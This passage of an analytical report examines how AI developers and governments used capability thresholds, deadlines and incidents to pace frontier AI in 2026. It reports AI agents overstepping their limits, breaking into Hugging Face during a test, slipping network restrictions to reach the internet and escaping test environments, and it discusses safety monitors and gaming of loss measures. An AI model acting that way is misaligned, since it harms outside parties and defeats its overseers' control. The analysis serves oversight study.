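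The declaration also required less of Anthropic than crossing a threshold would have under the old policy. Anthropic's plans for this threshold include security research, detailed records of its AI development, tests for harmful tendencies in its models, and risk reports with outside review. It had already begun or finished some of this work. According to Zinner, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications." Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP.

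Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its listed plans for the threshold don't include a pause, although its policy allows one whenever the company sees fit. Pausing releases is also less restrictive than the pause in development that the old policy implied, because the company can keep improving its models and using them itself.

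There seems to be a trade-off between candor and pressure to prepare. If crossing a threshold has severe consequences for a company, its managers have a strong reason not to find that a model has crossed it. Milder consequences let them be more candid but put less pressure on them to prepare. The Medicare funding warning is an extreme case of this weak pressure. Outside evaluators could ease the trade-off by deciding, instead of the company, whether a model has crossed the threshold, provided that they see the evidence and can publish their conclusion.

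### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The new version replaced four levels of risk with two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It stopped tracking persuasion. It also allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, as long as OpenAI said so publicly and judged that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. This made OpenAI's commitments openly depend on its rivals' conduct ten months before version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

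In June 2025, OpenAI said that it expected its coming models to reach the High threshold in biology. The next month, it applied the corresponding safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, although it had no definitive evidence that the system had crossed the threshold. In February 2026, again without definitive evidence, it applied safeguards against cyberattacks to its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic had also acted on the possibility that a model had crossed a threshold, in May 2025.

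Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework sets "alert thresholds" below its main capability thresholds, so that test results can prompt the company to prepare before a model becomes dangerous. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company added protections as a precaution. In September 2025, the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of its models.

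All three companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 without first proving that a model was dangerous, which is better than incentive theory alone would predict. But these safeguards were fairly affordable and let the companies keep selling their models. Anthropic says that ASL-3 came at a reasonable cost but warns that higher levels may not. The companies' behavior in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if a threshold required them to give up their market position.

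### A fixed date for publishing thresholds

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 allow a rough comparison between a threshold and a fixed date, because one duty had a deadline and the others depended on what the signatories' models could do. The sixteen signatories were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. They also promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

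Ten of the sixteen had published a framework by the end of the Paris summit, if xAI's draft counts:

| When they published | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| June 2024 to January 2025 | Naver |
| February 2025, by the end of the Paris summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (draft) |
| No framework in METR's December 2025 survey | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

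Three companies already had frameworks, so the date could have prompted at most seven of the other thirteen, or 54 percent, to publish theirs. The same share of US federal agencies fully met their interim deadline for the Year 2000 repairs. Six of the seven companies published in the last days before the summit or as it opened, which suggests that the date affected when they acted. The date was not the only influence, because the summit also gave companies an audience and governments were asking about their progress.

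The frameworks in METR's survey varied in quality, and not all of them had capability thresholds, a central part of what the signatories had promised. xAI said it would finish its draft within three months, but it missed that deadline and published the final version in August 2025. The six companies not in the survey faced no formal penalty.

Publishing a document is also much easier than building a safeguard. A few people can write a framework in several weeks, so a company that starts late can still finish on time. The Seoul deadline shows that a date can get many developers to complete a short task at about the same time, but not that a date would have got them to complete years of security work, or that the frameworks they published in a hurry changed how they developed their models.

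### From company policies to laws

Company frameworks then became a model for legislation, as Anthropic had hoped. Williams and Freund describe them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules. SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Violations can bring fines of up to $1 million. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which has similar requirements, in December 2025.

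Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must define levels of risk, decide in advance which risks are acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks meet that standard. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

These rules set a date by which a company must have a framework, but let the company write most of the thresholds. This solves part of the enforcement problem, because a company that ignores its published policy may now break the law. It does less to stop the company from weakening the policy first. Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic released version 3 of its policy less than two months after the law took effect, and it meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document.

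Karnofsky has noticed that lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do than what no company does. This helps explain why the American laws require developers to publish frameworks but not to pause at a given capability. It also means that voluntary policies influence legislation mainly through the parts companies carry out. Amodei now proposes federal legislation that would go further by requiring testing and audits, placing outside evaluators inside companies, and limiting how fast AI can improve itself.

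## Measurement evidence on whether a threshold crossing can be recognized

A company can respond to a capability threshold in time only if it can tell that a model has crossed it or soon will. Testers may not know which results indicate danger, or a good test may take so long that its results come too late. Models may also reach a clear, easily tested threshold much sooner than anyone forecast. In biological testing, results have been unclear and trials slow. Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 show how abruptly a crossing date can move.

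### Biological risk

The easiest way to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is to ask it questions. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, which put it in the "zone of ambiguity" about biological risk. Passing them does not prove that the risk is high, because making a weapon also requires obtaining materials, carrying out delicate laboratory steps and noticing when something has gone wrong.

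A more realistic test measures what people can do with a model's help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes an assessment in which novices attempt a simulation of an attack's core steps, some with a model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates shows how much the model helps.

Even a well-run trial of this kind can be inconclusive. Suppose 2 percent of novices would succeed without a model and 10 percent with one, the figure in Karnofsky's example of a dangerous model. A trial with 50 people in each group would produce, on average, one success without the model and five with it. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five even if the model made no difference. Researchers would need roughly 140 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard.

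Such trials are also slow. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. The delay matters more for reassuring results than for alarming ones. If an older model helped novices a great deal, a newer one with more biological knowledge probably would too, but a finding that the older model helped only a little may not hold for its successor.

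A developer could start work on a safeguard when a model passes the quick tests, then use the trial to decide whether to continue. It might spend some money unnecessarily, but it would not lose months waiting for the trial. Anthropic followed a similar logic when it activated ASL-3 as a precaution.

Researchers have similar trouble measuring how well models do AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these abilities as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. More generally, test scores usually show which of two models is better but not by how much. A rise from 70 to 80 percent might reflect a small improvement or a very large one, so a developer can't easily tell from a score how far its model is from a threshold.

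### Training compute in law

Lawmakers have avoided some of these problems by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any later training counts toward that total.

A developer can calculate this figure before training begins. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second will perform about 7 × 10^25 in 100 days. That is above the EU's threshold and below California's. The EU requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A compute threshold therefore works much like a deadline for the developer, because the developer knows when its training run is scheduled.

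A compute threshold is limited because operations are only a proxy for ability. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. If a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, an equally capable one would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 in a little over two years. The legal threshold would still be clear, but models could become dangerous without reaching it.

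Developers can also improve a model without more pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that rules for advanced AI largely assumed that more pretraining was the way to make models more capable. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers, which uses extra computation after training.

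By December 2026, the threshold of 10^26 operations had become a poor guide to which models were the most capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used fewer operations than this. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, the figure includes later training, and many of the models used considerably less. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10^26.

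By that figure alone, California's law would not cover some of the year's most capable models. The post also raises a problem for international agreements that would monitor only the largest groups of AI chips. If a leading model needs less computation than people thought, a developer with a smaller, unmonitored group of chips could catch up sooner. Legislators could lower the threshold, but the law would then cover more developers, and legislators would have to lower the threshold again as methods improved.

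### Pretraining loss as a common measure

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies compare their models by pretraining loss, or equivalently by perplexity (Pachocki, 2026). This measure reflects better methods as well as more computation. Developers would agree on limits based on it and other measurements, and would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a specific milestone.

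Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss at that point is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its overall loss is the average over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a 40 percent probability would have a loss of 0.92. At 45 percent, the loss would be 0.80. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

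Pachocki chose this measure because most other techniques mainly harness the intelligence that a model acquires by learning to predict text. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8. The models meanwhile progressed from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and new results in mathematics. Stanciuc also notes that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

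Loss has practical advantages over a laboratory trial because a developer can measure it without recruiting participants and before the later stages of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's response to the proposal, calls loss an excellent research tool that can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the disclosure and published the company's own figures, but argued that a limit based on loss has serious drawbacks.

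The most important one is that loss does not register gains from *reinforcement learning*, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces the behavior that succeeds. Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists these figures:

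| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same as the next two | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

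Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound, so a low loss is a good reason for concern but a high loss provides little reassurance. The reverse is true of quick biology tests, where a model's failure is reassuring but a pass proves little.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that among models with publicly available weights and the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as they did among the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. This suggests that a developer that would otherwise reach a dangerous score in 12 months would take about 23 months under a limit on loss, with a range of 16 to 34. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies. A company that could no longer improve its pretraining might put much more effort into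 later training, which would shorten the delay.

According to Faisal, Kaplan also objects that a limit could cause that shift, with companies building smaller pretrained models and relying more heavily on reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. The size of this effect is hard to predict because companies already have a strong incentive to use reinforcement learning.

### Gaming and comparing the numbers

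Companies could also manipulate their loss, since a developer near a limit would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give the example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any Z in the test text, so its average loss would be infinite. Auditors would notice this trick at once but might miss a subtler one. They would also have to judge unclear cases, such as a company that begins training its models to predict several tokens at a time.

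Kaplan warns against comparing the levels of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves, because each company uses its own data and units. Only the shapes are comparable. Models also divide text into tokens differently, which affects the average. Larsen and colleagues consider this problem fairly easy to solve, because a third party could create one test set for all companies. Even with a shared test set, auditors would still need to look at how each company trained its models.

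Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal. They think auditors would probably catch the worst manipulation and could improve the standard over time, and that companies could add limits on later training. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit kept them from using in new models. If the limit ended or a company broke it, models could improve very quickly. Thieves could also steal the unused methods and give them to a developer that had not accepted the limit.

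Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measurements: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade safety monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These measurements are closer to the dangers people want to prevent, but they bring back the difficulties of testing models. METR and Anthropic had already struggled to decide whether AI had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, even with access to the company's private data.

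Auditors inside the companies would also see models that the public cannot. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic's loss curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Outsiders who tested only released models could therefore have missed a threshold crossing that had already happened inside the company.

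### When the trend breaks

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) analyzes 13 OpenAI models, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have underestimated the later decline, even though both the number and the test were clear.

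Suppose developers had agreed on a limit 0.04 below the current best model and needed a year to build the safeguard it required. At the old rate, they would reach the limit in 0.04 ÷ 0.022 = 1.8 years, or 22 months, so they could wait ten months before starting and still finish on time. At the new rate, they would reach it in 0.04 ÷ 0.156 = 0.26 years, or about three months. Even if they started immediately, the safeguard would be about nine months late.

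METR later put the acceleration at between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If the old rate was 0.022 a year, this uncertainty changes the delay but not the conclusion:

| Yearly fall in loss | Time until the limit | A one-year safeguard started today |
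|---|---|---|
| 0.022 (old rate) | 22 months | Ready 10 months early |
| 0.088 (four times as fast) | 5.5 months | 6.5 months late |
| 0.156 (seven times as fast) | 3 months | 9 months late |
| 0.22 (ten times as fast) | 2 months | 10 months late |

A promise to pause also becomes harder to keep if the crossing date suddenly moves earlier. At seven times the old rate of progress, a developer that expected to have ten months to spare would instead have to pause for nine months.

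Outsiders would have learned of the change too late to help. OpenAI published its figures in November, nine months after the break. By then, loss would have fallen by about 0.12 at the new rate, three times the distance to the limit. Anyone still relying on the old trend would have discovered the crossing about six months after it happened. The real timing would be less regular, because loss falls in steps as a company trains new models, and one new model can cross a limit that the previous model was not close to reaching.

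People disagree about what caused the break. A comment in gw's Shortform (2026), on LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the rapid fall may not last. But even a temporary surge would bring the crossing date forward, and planners would not know at first whether it was temporary. Larsen and colleagues expect a similar rapid catch-up if companies accumulate methods behind a limit and then use them all together.

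Measurement may also account for part of the break. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. OpenAI has acknowledged that its test set is small, and it is unclear whether its figures account for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration.

Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, according to Techkoll. Two broad measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, show no similar acceleration. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use longer answers to solve problems, so their test scores need not move together with their loss. In 2026, a developer watching those indexes would have seen steadier progress, and a threshold based on one of them would have given a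 more stable crossing date.

But growth on capability indexes can also speed up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth in the best score on its index became 90 percent faster in April 2024, around when companies began to focus on reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A speedup of that size would cut the time to a crossing from 22 months to less than 12. A team that needs a year to finish a safeguard could still be almost on time, but only if it noticed the change and started immediately.

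### Matching the remedy to the problem

The remedies for unclear thresholds, late tests and sudden jumps are different. Suppose that a warning sign normally appears 18 months before a model becomes dangerous, and that a safeguard takes 12 months to build. A developer that starts at the warning sign has six months to spare. Each problem can use up that margin by itself:

| Problem | Time left when work starts | Delay to the safeguard | Possible remedy |
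|---|---|---|---|
| Managers spend nine months debating an unclear result | 9 months | 3 months | Decide in advance what to do if a result is unclear |
| Managers wait for an eight-month laboratory trial | 10 months | 2 months | Start work on the basis of the quick tests |
| Progress doubles in speed when the warning sign appears | 9 months | 3 months | Start before the warning sign, or pause at the threshold |

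The problems can also add up. If progress doubles and managers wait for the trial, work starts with only one month left, and the safeguard is 11 months late.

More precise tests would shorten the debate over whether a threshold has been crossed, and faster tests would produce results sooner, but neither would prevent capabilities from accelerating suddenly. A developer can reliably predict when it will cross a compute threshold because it chooses when to train, but that date may have little to do with when a model becomes dangerous. Loss tracks improvements in pretraining more closely, but it is much harder to predict when a model will cross a loss threshold.

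Developers could protect themselves against a jump with a larger safety margin. In the loss example, a margin of 0.022 gives a year's warning at the old rate but less than two months' at the new one. A year's warning at the new rate requires a margin of 0.156. If the old rate had continued, a developer using that larger margin would have started work about seven years before reaching the limit. Managers would probably struggle to defend such an early start, especially if the safeguard's technology was still changing.

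## What prompted AI companies and governments to act in 2026

The events of 2026 partly support the idea that institutions act mainly in response to shocks, and that thresholds and dates matter little. Managers may struggle to justify the expense of starting a safeguard years early because of a forecast, and will find it much easier after an AI system has broken into another company's computers. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training after its own agents caused trouble, but it also held back work on a new model, which had played no part in that trouble, because the model might have crossed a threshold.

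### The main steps and their likely causes

The last column of this table gives the apparent immediate cause of each step, based on companies' statements and news reports. Most steps had other causes too.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Most immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | OpenAI publishes a governance framework for regulators | Legal requirements in California and the EU |
| July | 1,386 employees of AI companies ask for tools to pace AI development | A forecast that AI could soon automate AI research |
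| July and August | OpenAI restricts internal use of its most advanced models and pauses some training for two weeks | Incident: its agents' break-in at Hugging Face |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses some work on its Astra model | Possible threshold crossing |
| 12 September | Leaders of four rival AI companies endorse a slower pace | Public and political pressure |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | Incident: an agent reached the internet during training |
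| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | A run of incidents |
| 10 November | Anthropic declares that it has met its AI research threshold | Threshold crossing, and perhaps its duty to investors |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Incident: the July break-in |
| 30 November | Anthropic pauses the general release of new advanced models | Safety measures that had fallen behind |

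Several of the most drastic steps came just after incidents, but one year of events is not enough to cleanly separate the effects of incidents from those of threshold crossings. More capable models are more likely both to cross thresholds and to do damage when something goes wrong, so crossings and incidents tend to occur together. Companies may also prefer to say that they followed a policy rather than that an accident forced them to act. And a list of actions leaves out the incidents and crossings after which nobody acted.

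The employees' statement is the clearest case of people acting on a forecast. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for one, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. (One proposed tool is a waiting period before a new model may help develop its successors.)

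John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. A fixed deadline provides some of this knowledge automatically. After the statement, employees of rival companies knew that many of their counterparts were worried, but not what any company would do or when. Signing also required very little of them. In the experiments by Dannenberg and colleagues, players' proposals, which cost them nothing, predicted a group's eventual contributions much less well than its early contributions did.

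### A break-in and a threshold in the same summer

In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each type of job before letting it resume.

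OpenAI announced further measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

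Under the company's policy, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), staff concluded on the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, that they could not rule out that Astra had this level of ability. The next day, OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

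Before Astra existed, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already called for this response. It requires sufficient safeguards during development for any model that reaches Critical, even if the company has no plans to release it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) likewise describes the slowdown as a requirement of the framework. OpenAI began restricting work on the model 25 days before it confirmed, on 1 September, that Astra had crossed the threshold.

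It is harder to tell whether the threshold would have had the same effect without the break-in. OpenAI had applied safeguards at its lower "High" threshold in July 2025 and February 2026 without a comparable shock, so a threshold can have some effect by itself. But those safeguards protected products that OpenAI went on to sell. It stopped parts of its own research only in the summer of 2026, just after learning what its agents could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week pause, which covered some of Astra's training, specifically to the break-in. The large run resumed on 28 August, after OpenAI set new safety and security requirements for it.

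Whatever the cause, OpenAI devoted substantial resources to monitoring and security. It estimated that its expanded monitoring system used about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitored. It also reported that making its systems more secure was very costly and delayed its research.

Anthropic moved staff after incidents of its own. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says the company reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three in which its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic then transferred about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused nonessential training. It has also credited its Responsible Scaling Policy with increasing security hiring but gave no figures, so it is hard to say whether the policy or the incidents had the larger effect on staffing.

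### What public pressure achieved

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that companies needed to pace the development of advanced AI. He warned that rogue agents might be able to take over the internet in as little as six months. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with the essay's direction.

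*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes several pressures on the CEOs. Data centers were unpopular, and many people feared a catastrophe. Less than two months before the midterm elections, members of Congress had noticed that they could win votes by cracking down on AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. The election's fixed date gave politicians a reason to take up the issue that fall, regardless of what AI models could do by then.

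The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, Sacks wrote, their endorsements would look like an attempt to shape regulation in their own favor. The companies did follow through on one part of Amodei's plan by letting outside evaluators work inside them, which can reveal how fast a company is moving but does not slow it down. OpenAI announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four organizations, including METR, would begin this work, and Amodei reports that Anthropic has started similar arrangements.

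The US government's main response came on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement asks companies to set up four layers of controls and audits, with roles for independent boards and outside evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presents it as Washington's answer to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far.

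Anthropic had once hoped that threshold crossings would rally governments, but incidents did more to bring the companies and President Trump together. The incidents did not make him favor strict rules, however. Days before the signing, he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

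California went further on 16 November by suing OpenAI over the break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If the state wins, the case could influence developers long after people stop talking about the break-in, because an internal warning that a company ignores might later help prove that the harm was foreseeable. Company thresholds usually lack this kind of outside penalty, although California could seek it only after the harm had occurred.

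### Focusing events and their limits

Political scientists call a shock that draws attention to a problem a *focusing event*, a term that John Kingdon popularized in the 1980s. Chatham House, a British research institute, describes such events as rare, highly visible, and concentrated in the harm they cause. They can change how political leaders see the drawbacks and benefits of acting, and create enough urgency to overcome opposition from people who would normally block a decision. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster of April 1986, for example, led to international agreements that Cold War tensions had previously prevented. Governments adopted the first two within five months.

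The amount of harm does not reliably predict how much governments will do. Chatham House compares three crises:

| Crisis | What helped or hindered a response | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis of 2007–08 | It hit all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, and central banks already had the power to act | Stricter banking rules in many countries |
| WannaCry, a 2017 cyberattack that infected more than 200,000 computers in a day | Technical experts could coordinate informally, but no international body was in charge | Reforms in the United Kingdom, but little internationally |
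| COVID-19 pandemic | Governments disputed its origins and blamed one another, and the WHO could not enforce its advice | Little lasting international machinery, despite more than 7 million recorded deaths |

The Hugging Face break-in most resembles WannaCry. Both were narrow technical failures, the people best able to fix them worked for a few companies, and no international body was responsible for responding. After each, companies made repairs quickly, but governments took only modest steps together. In September, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers, and Amodei mentions a new hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents.

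Relying on shocks has at least three drawbacks. First, attention fades. Chatham House notes that the opportunity to act closes as people turn to other matters or a new crisis begins. After the financial crisis, for example, Congress ordered the Federal Reserve to write early-intervention rules, but the Fed never finished them. AI has not yet had a comparable test, because new incidents kept renewing attention through the summer and fall of 2026. But in November, Amodei was still offering only an early outline of possible federal legislation.

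People also tend to prepare for a repeat of the last incident. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, uses the break-in to argue for stronger cybersecurity rules. It makes concrete proposals for them and promises proposals on pacing AI development "soon." Starting with cybersecurity is reasonable, since AI agents were already attacking real systems. But stronger network security would do little to stop someone from using a model to make a biological weapon, and no incident of that kind has drawn attention to the gap.

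The most serious drawback is that the harm has to come first. If the disaster itself is the first warning, work on the safeguard starts only afterward. Security that takes eighteen months to build would be ready eighteen months after the first theft of a dangerous model. OpenAI was able to make many of its changes within weeks of the break-in, and the damage was limited enough to leave time for them. A company that helped somebody start a pandemic might not get another chance to improve its safeguards.

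Warnings seem to have had less effect without a shock. According to a New York Times investigation that Basu summarizes, OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If this is right, the company already had some of the information it needed, but the break-in made that information much harder to ignore.

### Whether plans written in advance made a difference

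Defenders of thresholds can argue that even if shocks get people's attention, thresholds still matter because they tell people what to do once they are willing to act. Chatham House finds that crises speed up the use of existing laws, institutions and emergency procedures but rarely create new ones. On this view, an if-then commitment is worth writing even if nobody takes it seriously until something goes wrong.

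OpenAI's handling of Astra supports this argument. By August 2026, the company had already defined a Critical model and required protection for such a model during development. Staff did not have to negotiate the definition or the requirement while the test results were coming in, and they restricted work on the model within a day of reaching their conclusion. Without the policy, they might still have acted, but they would first have had to agree on what counted as dangerous enough.

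OpenAI's second pause provides similar evidence. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, as 北京商报 reports. OpenAI had expanded this system after the July break-in, aiming to raise alerts within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. So the response to one incident helped the company catch the next, even though its new network controls had not closed the gap.

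OpenAI also had a written safety case for the training run. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Because the first assumption proved false, OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The trigger was a failed assumption, which was much easier to recognize than a dangerous level of ability. But OpenAI says it decided on the wider pause afterward, so the safety case may not have required it. OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites, which probably added to the pressure.

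OpenAI's pause in frontier AI training lasted eleven days. The company had promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it made that judgment itself. Reuters reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that OpenAI barred its most advanced models from the internet during training.

The July break-in is the best evidence against relying on plans written in advance. Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated as Critical, was not involved, so the agents that attacked Hugging Face must have run on models below that threshold. The framework's explicit requirement for safeguards during development did not yet apply to those models. OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the attack, but the attack happened during an evaluation in which the company had reduced safeguards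 to measure the models' full abilities. Its policy had focused on the wrong stage of a model's life, and OpenAI has since acknowledged that it needs to go beyond its current framework.

Shocks can also lead people to write better rules for the next time. During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began scoring the largest banks on their importance to the world economy, and a bank that scores above a set level automatically faces stricter supervision. The US rule on bank capital similarly followed the failures of the 1980s. In each case, the shock made people willing to act, and they used that willingness to set a condition that could still apply after their attention had faded.

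Dates mattered less in 2026, at least in the most drastic decisions. OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework in May to show how its practices matched emerging legal requirements, some of which had dates attached. The framework was a document rather than a new safeguard, like those that companies published for the Paris summit.

### A deadline for red lines

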